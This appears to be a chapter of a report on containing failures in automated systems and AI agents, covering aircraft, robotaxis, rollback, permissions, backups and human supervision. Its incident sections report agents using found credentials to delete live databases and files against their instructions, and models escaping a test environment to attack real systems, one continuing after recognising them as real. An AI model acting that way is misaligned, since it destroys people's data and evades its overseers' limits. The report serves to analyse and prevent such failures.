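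The head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division said in December 2026 that the system had saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). The true number may be higher, because Lockheed Martin's web page *Auto GCAS* gives the same totals but describes plans for 2020 as still to come, which suggests the count is out of date. According to that page, flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground had accounted for 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths. Israel is about to install the system on its F-16s, and the US Navy plans to fit it to two types of aircraft, according to the trade magazine Aviation Week.

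These totals leave out any crashes that the system failed to prevent, so they don't give a success rate. The tests before its introduction are more informative about that rate. Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* reports 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 flights without a failure. The programme nearly didn't reach that stage. The Air Force halted an earlier version in the 1990s on the basis of accident data, but a 2003 review found that the analysis had left out flying hours. Adding them showed that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft occurred because pilots reacted too late or were incapacitated.

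The designers gave the system three requirements in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. Preventing collisions came last, although it is the system's purpose, because the system protects nobody if pilots switch it off, and one pilot told researchers that a single false activation would probably make them do so. Engineers therefore had to find out when an automatic recovery would annoy a pilot. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds and angles and started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. From the results, engineers chose a limit of 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which a recovery would still clear the ground. If the system waits until this limit, it should rarely interrupt a pilot who is in control, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up.

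Pilots can also override an Auto GCAS recovery, choose a smaller safety margin for low flying or turn the system off. The system does not activate during landing or refuelling. If it detects that a part it depends on has failed, it does nothing and leaves the pilot in charge, because a navigation error could otherwise make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. A driverless car has nobody to leave in charge, so it needs a different response if its monitor fails.

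Auto GCAS also has an unusually well-defined task. The terrain is mapped and doesn't move, and pulling up is nearly always the right response. An agent that handles a company's email has no comparable response, so the F-16's record is better evidence for the method than for its use on agents.

### What counts as a safe state?

A fallback should bring the system to a safe state, where it can be expected to do no further harm. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a failed train that comes to a halt. Hobbs and colleagues mention aircraft, which can't stop in the air but can circle in a clear area, and spacecraft, which can wait in a safe orbit.

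Some systems do harm by stopping. An automated insulin pump adjusts its dose every few minutes using readings from a glucose sensor. If the readings stop, the pump could give the wearer a dangerous overdose if it kept adjusting the dose by guesswork. But if it shut off, a person with type 1 diabetes may become seriously ill within hours from lack of insulin. Many pumps instead revert to a background dose that the wearer and a doctor chose in advance. Engineers use the term degraded operation for when a system keeps its essential function running after turning off a more advanced one.

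The preset dose is less accurate than one a working algorithm would choose, but much more predictable. But if the wearer's blood sugar was already falling when the readings stopped, even the usual dose could be too much, so the pump also needs to alert the wearer.

### Cruise, October 2023

For driverless cars, the usual safe state is a stop, preferably out of the way of traffic. The industry calls this a "minimal risk condition", but Koopman (2024) notes in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the standard defining the term requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, not one that minimizes it.

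On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless taxi in the next lane. The taxi belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. It hit her at 18.6 miles per hour and ran over her. Koopman reconstructed what followed from an investigation that Cruise had commissioned:

| Seconds after the taxi hit her | Event |
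|---|---|
| 0 | The software wrongly registers a collision with the side of the car |
| 1.78 | The car stops with the pedestrian underneath |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over, dragging her |
| 3.8 | A front wheel spins because her body is resisting the car's movement |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect and see that the car is already pulling over |
| 5.8 | The wheel slip makes the software begin a gradual stop |
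| 8.8 | The car comes to rest |

The car dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour, and she survived with severe injuries. The investigation identified no hardware or software failure, so this was another accident in which the parts worked as built. The fallback, which was to move out of the traffic, relied on the same model of its surroundings as the normal driving software. That software had lost track of the pedestrian, so one error made both dangerous. Moving might have been sensible after a minor collision with another car. The detection of wheel slip limited the harm, because the car might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet.

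The car moved again a twentieth of a second after stopping. Koopman argues that it should not have moved without approval from remote staff, because its recent data showed that it had probably hit a person. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) concludes that waiting for confirmation would have prevented the dragging. Cruise recalled the software, which was running on 950 vehicles. According to NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, Cruise described the defect as the car trying to pull over when it should have stayed where it was.

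### San Francisco's power cut, December 2025

Waiting for remote staff can also go wrong, especially if many cars do it at once. On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut the power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and they wait for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. At about 5 p.m. requests rose well above normal and the answers slowed. Some cars waited at dark junctions, which added to the congestion, and Waymo suspended its service at about 5.55 p.m.

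Waymo (2026) told California's regulator that 829 of its cars had operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. and had made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer, some of which had other causes, such as ordinary traffic. In more than 96 per cent of these stops the car eventually drove on by itself, and in the rest people had to retrieve it. The county's transport authority, SFCTA, wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, but it seems to have counted each stop as a separate car. Its count of at least 63 manual retrievals agrees with Waymo's percentage.

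The stopped Waymos endangered other people, though no moving one appears to have hurt anyone. SFCTA reports that at least three stopped cars hindered the emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that the city's dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency workers 31 times, and that one call took 53 minutes to reach a representative.

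Delays grow when requests arrive faster than remote workers can answer them. Suppose 20 workers each need one minute per request, and can together answer 1,200 an hour. The wait is usually short if 1,100 requests arrive each hour, but at 1,500 the backlog grows by 300 every hour, and a car that requests help after the first hour waits 15 minutes. These figures are invented because Waymo declined to tell the city how many remote workers it has for each car. But any team of fixed size has a limit, and in a power cut the whole fleet sends requests at the same time.

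Stanford CIS, a law-school centre that studies technology, noted that some robotaxis were also blocking others, so staff might have had to move particular cars first. This is hard to arrange if the software and the remote staff treat every car as independent. For a fleet, it is more useful to analyse what happens if every car falls back within the same hour. An analyst who considered only one car would probably have rated a two-minute wait at a junction as a minor failure.

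Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, and a way to mark an area as blacked out so that its cars ask for help less often. Both changes reduce the number of cars that wait, but they also remove some of the checks Waymo had introduced as a precaution. Neither stopping nor clearing the road is safe as a fixed rule, since Cruise's car should have stayed still and many of Waymo's should have moved. The right choice depends on what is around the car, which the software has to assess when its assessments may be unreliable.

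### Undoing what an agent has done

Software agents have an advantage over cars because many of their actions are reversible. The simplest precaution is a dry run, in which the agent works out what a command would change without changing it. Before deleting inactive customers, for example, the database agent could report that the command would delete 4,312 customer records, including those of 19 customers who are owed refunds. A dry run helps only if someone or something checks the report, and the report may be out of date if the data change before the real command runs.

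A transaction gives stronger protection by grouping steps so that either all take effect or none do. Databases have worked this way for decades, and several research projects in 2026 extended the idea to agents. *Atomix* (2026) gives the example of an agent that books a flight, a hotel and a car, then sends a confirmation email. The tools run when the agent calls them, but their effects become permanent only when a separate program confirms that the whole group is ready. If the hotel is full, the program can cancel the flight and the car before the email goes out.

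A system can undo a completed step only if it saved the right information beforehand. *CoAgent* (2026) points out that nothing can reconstruct a deleted database from the command that deleted it. Before carrying out an action, its tools therefore save everything needed to reverse it, such as a copy of the database's structure and contents. Each tool also includes a program that can restore the earlier state. *Planarian* (2026) instead saves versions of an agent's whole working environment, and reports that users could recover from the agent's mistakes with little overhead.

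*Cordon* (2026) measured how transactions affected running time on 45 risky workflows. Without them, an agent took an average of 25.55 seconds per task. When the system held risky transactions for approval and then approved them all, the average rose by 22.7 per cent, including the wait. When the system rejected them, the average fell by 7.5 per cent, but only because the agent stopped before completing the later steps. An extra six seconds is a small delay for protecting a customer database, though a real employee might take much longer to approve a transaction than the test allowed.

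Another method, transactional no-regression, is for agents that repair faults in running systems. If a repair leaves the system worse off, the agent must undo it before trying something else. Pan and colleagues list this among the controls for an agent's working loop. It would address Hochstein's fear of agents that make an outage worse while trying to fix it, but only for damage that the system measures. A repair that restored a website but corrupted its order history could pass as an improvement if the system didn't check the order history.

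Rollback becomes much harder when an agent has changed several systems. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) describes a task in which an agent edits files, adds records to a database and calls a web service. Each of these systems keeps old versions in its own way or not at all. Researchers have studied coordinated rollback for databases and for cloud applications, but not for a mixture like this. If several agents are working at once, undoing one agent's changes must also leave the others' work intact.

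Some actions have no undo at all. *L3M* (2026) and *CoAgent* both classify an agent's actions by whether the system can reverse them:

| Action | Can the system undo it? |
|---|---|
| Changing a file | Yes, if it saved the old version first |
| Deleting a database | Yes, if it copied the contents first |
| Sending code to a shared server | No, because others may already have seen or used it |
| Requesting a web page | No, because the other server has received the request |
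| Sending an email outside the company | No |
| Making a payment | No |

A company can try to correct an irreversible action, for example by requesting a refund or apologising, but the result depends on other people. The same is true of a disclosure of private data, and a physical injury may have no remedy. *CoAgent* makes an agent wait before any irreversible action until the agents ahead of it have finalised their work, so that it does not send a payment based on a change that another agent later withdraws. Designers can apply the same principle within a single task by putting the irreversible steps last, after every check that might reveal a mistake.

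Even reversible actions eventually become permanent. *CoAgent* discards the information saved for undoing actions once an agent finalises its work, so a mistake discovered later can't be undone. Similarly, a deletion becomes permanent once the company's thirty-day backups expire.

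## How can the damage from a failure be contained?

A company can undo an agent's mistake only if the agent has not also destroyed the means of undoing it. Containment therefore relies on limits that the agent cannot change and that hold even when it has completely misjudged its situation. Instructions are not enough, because an agent can break them. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that on 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. The agent's instructions forbade destructive actions without explicit permission. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) adds that when the founder, Jer Crane, asked for an explanation, the agent listed the safety rules it had broken.

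### Permissions and isolation

The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. According to SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses*, Crane had given it a routine task in a test area. When a credential did not work, the agent found another in an unrelated file and used it to delete the live data in nine seconds. Railway, the cloud company that stored the data, reports in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the credential gave access to everything in the customer's account, the widest access Railway offers. Railway also issues credentials for a single project, but its website did not make it obvious which kind to choose.

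Under the principle of "least privilege", a system gets only the permissions its task needs. An agent without permission to delete can't delete for any reason, so the limit guards even against misjudgements that nobody has foreseen. But the agent gets stuck whenever a task needs more permissions, and busy people may grant too many in advance to avoid the interruptions. The limit also fails if the agent can find a stronger credential. When critics said PocketOS had allowed the agent too much access, Crane replied, "Didn't give it access, it found it," as Information Age reports. Whether access was given or found hardly matters for containment, because an agent effectively has the permissions of every credential it can find.

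Excessive permissions also played a part in an outage at Amazon's cloud division in December 2025. The Financial Times reported that engineers had let Amazon's own coding agent, Kiro, change a live system. Kiro decided to delete and recreate the environment, and the interruption lasted 13 hours. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, the newspaper also found that Amazon's AI tools had the same permissions as the engineers using them, and that no second person had to approve the change. Amazon attributes the outage to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI", and says the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. It says the outage affected one cost-reporting service in one of its 39 regions and that no customer enquired about it. It also denies the newspaper's claim that a second event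 affected its cloud business.

The two accounts agree about the missing limit, since Amazon told the newspaper that the engineer had broader permissions than expected. Amazon is right that a person with those permissions could have caused the same outage. But the permissions don't explain why Kiro deleted a working environment, which an engineer might have hesitated to do. Amazon has since required a second person to review access to live systems, which is sensible whichever account is correct.

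Isolation keeps a failure inside one part of a company's systems. In September 2026 a coding agent was assigned to rebuild a test environment for software that analyses stock-option prices. The environment contained links to folders of live files, and the agent treated those folders as part of the test area. It deleted about 48,000 live files in under two minutes, according to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*. Isolation works only if the separation is real, so somebody should check whether a harmless action can cross it before the agent starts. Isolation also makes the agent less useful, because the agent can't repair a live system it can't reach.

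### Caps, staged release and switches

A cap limits how much an agent can do within its permissions. Suppose a customer-service agent can issue refunds of up to $1,000, handles 100 requests an hour, and begins to approve every request by mistake. If staff take eight hours to notice, the company could lose

$1,000 × 100 × 8 = $800,000

If a company capped the claims its AI agent could pay at $50,000 a day, it would lose at most that much in a day. But after a product recall, fifty valid claims of $1,000 would reach the cap, and the agent would have to turn away the fifty-first customer. The cap must apply to the company's total, because a hundred copies of the agent with separate caps could lose $5 million a day. The cap must also cover every account, which Knight Capital's controls did not.

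Staged release limits the harm when a new version has a fault that affects every copy. The developer gives the version to a small share of users, waits, and then extends it to more. If CrowdStrike had first sent its faulty file to 1 per cent of the 8.5 million computers it disabled, and had waited for reports, about 85,000 would have crashed. With security software, waiting leaves the other computers exposed to new attacks. The method also depends on the fault appearing early. CrowdStrike's fault would have appeared at once, but an updated agent that makes a disastrous mistake once in 10,000 tasks has about a 90 per cent chance of completing a first stage of 1,000 tasks without one.

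A circuit breaker stops a system automatically when some measurement crosses a threshold. American stock exchanges normally pause trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7 per cent in a day. For an agent, the trigger might be 20 deletions in a minute or an unusually large bill. A breaker can stop a cascade from spreading by cutting the connection it travels through, but it also interrupts legitimate work that looks unusual, such as a planned clear-out of old records. A breaker also works only if a warning sign appears before the worst of the harm. PocketOS lost its database through a single command, so a breaker that counted deletions would not have prevented the loss.

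An off switch limits how long a failure lasts. It can't undo harm already done, and it depends on somebody noticing in time, which nobody could have done in the nine seconds at PocketOS. It must also work without the agent's cooperation, for example by cancelling its credentials, and it must reach every copy. In July 2026 Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the bill would require large developers to be able to throttle, suspend or shut down their most powerful models on the order of the Secretary of Homeland Security. Throttling is useful because a shutdown would disrupt everyone who relies on the model. None of these measures would affect copies that people had already downloaded to their own computers.

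### Backups and the deletions of 2026

A separate backup limits data loss to whatever has changed since the last copy. PocketOS was offline for 30 hours, and its customers temporarily lost access to their bookings. The company's backups appeared to be lost too, because the agent's command had acted on them. But Railway kept copies at another site in case of hardware failures and natural disasters, and it used these to restore the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026).

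A delay before deletion would have made the recovery much easier. Customers who deleted data through Railway's website had 48 hours to change their minds, but the programming interface that the agent used deleted data immediately. Another customer had lost data on 13 April, eleven days before PocketOS did. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee explained that deletions through this interface were immediate and permanent. Railway extended the 48-hour delay to the interface after the PocketOS case. The delay means that Railway has to store deleted data for two more days, and customers who want their data gone have to wait.

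Other deletions followed. The OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) records complaints from several developers in July. In October the makers of a Swedish reality show lost the final cut of an entire season. *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (Landymore, 2026) recounts that a newspaper's sources blamed an AI agent. The broadcaster's programme director denied that an agent had acted independently and said the big problem was a backup that did not work. In November Claude deleted a law professor's syllabus and a year of lecture notes during a task that involved renumbering pages. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) reports that the professor recovered the files only because Dropbox kept earlier versions that Claude could not reach.

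| Data deleted in 2026 | Missing limit | What was left |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS database (April) | Narrow permissions and a delay before deletion | Railway's copies at another site |
| Stock-options project (September) | Real separation between test and live files | No usable file history and apparently no remote backup |
| Swedish television season (October) | A working backup | Raw footage, which editors must cut again |
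| Professor's notes (November) | Permission to edit files without deleting them | Earlier versions in Dropbox |

In these four cases, the final loss depended much more on what the deletion left intact than on how foolish the mistake was. The cases don't indicate how often agents delete data, because deletions that are quickly reversed rarely make the news.

A backup also covers only the kinds of loss its designers planned for. Another Railway customer accidentally deleted the contents of a database, but not the storage volume that held it, and asked Railway to recover the data as it had for PocketOS. In the thread *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, Railway replied that the two scenarios were very different because its safeguards were for the deletion of a whole volume. A company can find such gaps by practising a restore for each kind of loss. Each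 extra copy of the data also increases the risk of a leak.

### Tests and standards for limits on agents

Sohail and Haider (2026), in *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI*, tested several limits together in a working application for managing clients. In their design, a language model interprets the user's request and proposes an action but has no direct access to the database. The model can choose only from a published list of actions, each of which specifies the information it needs and who may use it. Ordinary software hides the actions this user is not allowed to take, rejects incomplete or ambiguous requests, and holds sensitive or multi-step work until the user approves it. The application then carries out the action through its own code, which again checks the user's permissions and whether the data belong to the right workspace.

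Sohail and Haider used 25 test tasks, many of which they had designed to provoke mistakes. They ran each task once with the extra protections on and once with them off, and left the application's own checks on both times. The model was OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, which was cheap and not very capable.

| | Protections on | Protections off |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Unsafe actions that took effect | 0 | 2 |
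| Tasks that needed a person after the first request | 8 | 0 |
| Average time for a routine action | about 6.0 seconds | about 4.5 seconds |

Both unsafe actions affected the wrong client. In one task, a user asked to change John's phone number, but the database contained three Johns. Without the protections, the model chose the wrong one and reported success. With them, the software listed all three and asked which one the user meant. The application's own checks had stopped other mistakes, such as attempts to create an invoice without permission, but they could not catch this one because the user was allowed to change clients' details and the request was in the correct form.

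The protections also helped the model finish its work. When a request lacked an email address and a phone number, the software listed the missing items, and the model asked the user for them. Without the protections, the model received only a general error and guessed until something worked. Part of this gain may be specific to the test, since Sohail and Haider designed the system to rely on those messages and then removed them.

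The safety result is encouraging but rests on few trials. If each task had an 8 per cent chance of an unsafe action, a run of 25 tasks would still have none about one time in eight. Because Sohail and Haider turned off all the protections at once, the test also can't show how much each contributed. They describe some limits, such as hiding forbidden actions, as guarantees that hold whatever the model does, but that is true only while the rules are correct and up to date. An early version worked out each user's permissions only at the start of a session, so it missed later changes.

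Agents that operate machines need limits on movement, heat and force as well as on data. In August 2026 Anthropic opened a research preview of its Model Hardware Standard, a shared specification for connecting agents to equipment such as microscopes and robotic arms. Each device gets a driver, a program that translates simple commands such as "set temperature". The driver also produces a file for the agent that lists what the device can measure, what the agent can adjust and which safety limits apply. The Next Web's *Anthropic tests a new standard for Claude* gives the example of limits on a robot arm's speed and angles.

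The standard lets an agent write a script that devices run without the agent reasoning at each step. A limit that the driver enforces would still apply while the script runs, but one that the agent had only read about might not. The limits also depend on correct information about the device, and users supply some of it, such as the weight of a robot arm. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's physical reasoning still needs expert oversight. For example, researchers at the drug company Genentech had to help Claude recognise that errors caused by foaming samples were not software bugs. Anthropic and its partners plan to build more safety evaluations during the preview, so for now the standard is better evidence of where engineers want to place limits than of how well those limits work.

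### The arithmetic of layers

Since any one of these limits can fail, engineers combine several, an approach they call defence in depth. Suppose three barriers each fail to stop a dangerous action one time in ten. If they fail independently, the chance that all three fail is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

so only one dangerous action in 1,000 gets through. Three mediocre barriers would then be as good as one excellent barrier, and usually much cheaper.

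Now suppose that some shared cause, such as one administrator's error, disables all three barriers on a fraction *c* of occasions. If each barrier still fails one time in ten overall, the chance that all three fail is

*c* + (1 − *c*) × [(0.1 − *c*) / (1 − *c*)]³

The first term is the chance that a shared cause makes all three barriers fail. The second is the chance that the shared cause is absent but all three fail separately. This is the same idea as the beta factor for common-cause failures.

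| How often the shared cause disables all three | Dangerous actions that get through |
|---|---|
| Never | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 time in 100 | 1 in 93 |
| 1 time in 20 | 1 in 20 |
| 1 time in 10 | 1 in 10 |

A shared cause present only 1 per cent of the time makes the three barriers about eleven times less effective. Adding a fourth barrier with the same weakness would improve the result only from 1 in 93 to 1 in 99. In the last row, the second and third barriers add no protection.

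Barriers can also fail together when each one is working as designed, because they all look for the same thing. In Sohail and Haider's test, the application's checks on permissions, workspaces and valid forms were coded separately, but none checked whether the user had meant a different John, so the three gave no more protection against that mistake than one would have. A company should therefore count its barriers separately for each kind of failure, and ask what single mistake or false belief would defeat them all.

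### Anthropic's July 2026 disclosure

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had got out of an isolated test environment and reached live systems at Hugging Face. Anthropic then looked for similar events in its own security tests and published the results nine days later in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

In the tests, a model had to break into simulated computers and find a hidden piece of information. Its instructions stated that everything was a simulation and that it had no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular. Neither company had checked every possible connection to confirm that the machines were offline.

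Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that in six of them a model gained unauthorised access to real systems, which belonged to three organisations in total. Four of the six runs affected the same organisation, and in these the model got into a database containing several hundred rows of real data, which Anthropic considers the most serious effect. In another incident, a model's actions affected 15 real systems, including one belonging to a security company that had no connection with the test.

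The earliest incidents dated from April, but nobody noticed them until the review in July. The two organisations Anthropic had reached by publication had not detected anything either. Occasional spot checks would probably have missed the problem, since a random sample of 1,000 runs would have had only about a 4 per cent chance of including any of the six. Once Anthropic searched all the relevant records, it identified the three incidents within about a day.

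Several barriers might have prevented the harm, but most relied on the false assumption that the test was properly contained. Anthropic had left off the filters and monitoring it normally uses in its public products because it wanted to measure what the models could do without them. It considers this safe only when a test is properly contained. Nobody was monitoring the logs in real time. The instructions also impaired the models' own judgement by telling them that nothing they encountered could be real.

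The three models responded differently to evidence that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised in all four of its runs that the system was real, but it did not stop. Claude Mythos 5 considered that it might be on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was not. An unreleased research model concluded that its target was real and ended the attack. Anthropic hopes that newer models behave better, but it warns against drawing firm conclusions from three incidents that were not a controlled comparison.

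Anthropic describes the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that surrounds a model and connects it to its tools. Anthropic notes that the models were carrying out their assigned task under an arguably reasonable belief, and that none pursued a goal of its own. Its account explains why the way out was open and why the models began to attack real systems, but it is less convincing for the four runs in which Opus 4.7 continued after recognising that the system was real. Anthropic also concedes that Mythos 5 went to lengths that fell short of ideal behaviour, whatever it believed about its surroundings.

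When Anthropic published this account, no independent reviewer had reported on the failure. The company was still discussing a review with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and METR would have access to all the transcripts. Until such a review is done, the classification depends on Anthropic's reading of its own failure. Pan and colleagues' level-by-level analysis of test escapes seems to fit better here than a single label, because fixing the environment, the models' conduct or the human oversight could have prevented or reduced the harm.

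### Do safeguards cause accidents of their own?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that adding more layers of protection can backfire. He studied systems that are complex, so that small failures combine in ways the operators can't foresee or even understand at the time, and tightly coupled, so that one event quickly leads to the next. He held that serious accidents in such systems are rare but inevitable. A new safeguard adds parts and connections, which create new ways to fail. One of his examples is the Fermi reactor near Detroit, where part of the fuel melted in 1966 after a piece of metal that engineers had installed as a safety measure came loose and blocked the coolant.

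The CrowdStrike outage fits this argument well, since the software that crashed the computers was there to protect them. Safeguards also change how people behave. If each of three barriers wrongly blocks 2 per cent of legitimate actions, and they do so independently, together they block

1 − 0.98³ ≈ 6 per cent

With ten such barriers, the figure is 18 per cent, and employees will look for ways around them. People may also take less care if they believe another barrier will catch their mistakes, as may have happened in Anthropic's tests.

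Researchers on "high-reliability organisations" replied that some organisations run complex, tightly coupled systems for years with very few serious accidents. In the 1980s Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts studied American aircraft carriers, where crews launch and land jets every minute or so on a short, crowded deck. They found that crews trained constantly, checked one another's work, and let whoever knew most about a problem make the decision, regardless of rank. The crews also treated small errors as valuable information. In one case, a seaman on the carrier *Carl Vinson* reported losing a tool on the deck. Commanders diverted airborne aircraft to land bases until the crew found it, and the next day they commended the seaman at a ceremony.

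The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories against the history of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). The weapons had an excellent safety record, so Sagan expected the evidence to favour the high-reliability view, but the archives contained many near-accidents. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, a guard at a base in Minnesota shot at an intruder on the fence, probably a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm. At a base in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned this alarm, itself a safeguard, into the signal to launch, and pilots ran to fighters armed with nuclear weapons before an officer stopped them.

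Companies that use AI agents lack some advantages of an aircraft carrier's crew, which repeats much the same operations thousands of times with equipment that changes slowly. A company may replace the model behind its agent several times a year. But Perrow's objection applies more to some safeguards than to others. Removing an agent's permission to delete makes the system simpler, and a spending cap can interact with little else. Monitors, automatic repairs and agents that supervise other agents add much more complexity, so they need stronger evidence that they prevent more failures than they cause.

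Any company can adopt some practices of high-reliability organisations, such as rewarding people who report mistakes and searching for failures before anyone complains. Anthropic did such a search when an accident at another company prompted it to review its old test records. If it had reviewed them routinely, it might have discovered the open connection in April.

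## Can a human supervisor stop a failing system in time?

Many companies count on a person to stop an AI system that goes wrong. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a survey of 86 deployed agent systems, in which 74 per cent relied mainly on human evaluation and 68 per cent ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. To prevent harm, a supervisor must notice that something is wrong, understand it, decide to intervene, and act, all within the time available:

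notice + understand + decide + act < time until serious harm

If a supervisor has an 80 per cent chance of completing each of four steps in time, the chance of completing them all is 0.8⁴, or about 41 per cent.

### How much time there is

PocketOS lost its live database in nine seconds, too little time for anyone to complete these steps. The agent that deleted a developer's live files in September took slightly longer. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports that it deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds, based on a Reddit post that the developer later removed. That averages 468 files a second. At that rate, a supervisor who stopped the agent after half a minute would still have lost about 14,000 files.

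The operator's response in the 2018 Uber crash in Tempe can be timed because the test car had a camera facing her as she sat behind the wheel. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car was travelling at 45 miles per hour and its sensors detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact. The operator looked up at the road about 1 second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

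She therefore reacted quickly, in about a second, but far too late. A car braking at 6 metres per second squared needs about 34 metres to stop from that speed. A person who saw the pedestrian as early as the sensors did would have had almost 4 seconds to understand the situation and decide what to do before having to brake. People may see less than sensors at night, but the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

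More time helps only if the supervisor can use it. Knight Capital's employees had 45 minutes, but they misunderstood the cause and spread the fault to seven more servers. In another case, a director of AI alignment at Meta understood the problem immediately but couldn't stop it in time. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes how she saw an agent called OpenClaw begin a mass deletion of her email and sent stop commands from her phone, which had no effect. By the time she reached her computer and ended the program, it had permanently deleted more than 200 emails.

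### The ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why supervisors are often unprepared. Automation takes over the routine work and leaves a person to deal with whatever it can't do. But people learn to handle emergencies partly by doing the routine work, so the better the system performs, the less practice its supervisor gets. Hochstein discusses a proposal by the software engineer Boris Tane to have AI agents respond first to outages and call in an engineer only for new kinds of problems. The engineer would then face only the hardest cases, without recent practice on easier ones.

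Supervisors also pay less attention to a system that rarely fails, which researchers call automation complacency. Suppose a system makes a dangerous error in one task in 1,000 and its supervisor catches 80 per cent of these errors, so that one task in 5,000 does harm. The developers then make the system ten times more reliable, and the supervisor, who now hardly ever sees an error, catches only 10 per cent. The share of tasks that do harm becomes

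0.0001 × 0.9 = 0.00009

or about one in 11,000. The new system is safer, but harm has fallen by only a little over half. A company that assumed its supervisor was as alert as before would expect one harmful task in 50,000.

Wang and colleagues describe a Tesla driver who died in 2016 after months of using the car's Autopilot system, which he had praised in online videos. Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of his last trip, and he kept his hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds of that time, despite seven visual and six audible warnings.

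In Tempe, the operator was on her second lap of an established test route and had placed her phone at the bottom of the centre console. The NTSB called her long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, and found that Uber had not adequately recognised this risk or taken effective measures against it. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking without fully replacing them, and its software was not designed to brake hard once a crash had become unavoidable, so the design relied on the operator to act in situations where she was least likely to be ready.

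Attention can lapse much faster than this when people supervise agents. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each did six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two of the tasks. In another two it had a defect that made the supplied checks fail, and in the remaining two it had a "silent" defect that passed them. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

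Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39 per cent. For 79 per cent of the defects they missed, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Skilled programmers did better than beginners, but people who often used agents did no better than those who rarely did.

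A visible failure seemed to make participants more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure is based on six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. The experiment may also overstate how well human supervisors catch defects, since two-thirds of the tasks contained one and an agent in real use may fail far less often.

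### A study of 695 incidents

Wang and colleagues looked for the same problems outside the laboratory. They started with 3,754 records from two public collections, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository, as of 17 June 2026. To find incidents involving agents, they searched for the names of 98 products, records tagged "agentic", and titles containing "agent" or "bot". After removing duplicates, they had 950 candidates. They excluded 255 because the system was not an agent, nothing had failed, or the failure did not arise between the agent and the people using or encountering it, which left 695 incidents.

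Two researchers developed the categories from a random sample of 200 incidents and revised them over more than sixteen rounds. Both then coded the same 139 incidents separately, with good agreement. They counted an incident as low autonomy if the user was involved in each of the system's contributions, and as high autonomy if the agent took the lead while the user delegated, approved or watched. Of the 695 incidents, 453 were low autonomy and 242 were high autonomy. An incident could show several of the 12 failure modes.

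| Failure mode | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| People don't know they are dealing with an AI, or in what role | 63 | 25 |
| People can't tell where information came from | 184 | 40 |
| Users can't see what the agent is doing | 19 | 19 |
| Users can't easily pause, redirect or limit it | 45 | 36 |
| The agent goes beyond what users thought they had delegated | 170 | 91 |
| Nobody notices an error before it has effects | 114 | 38 |
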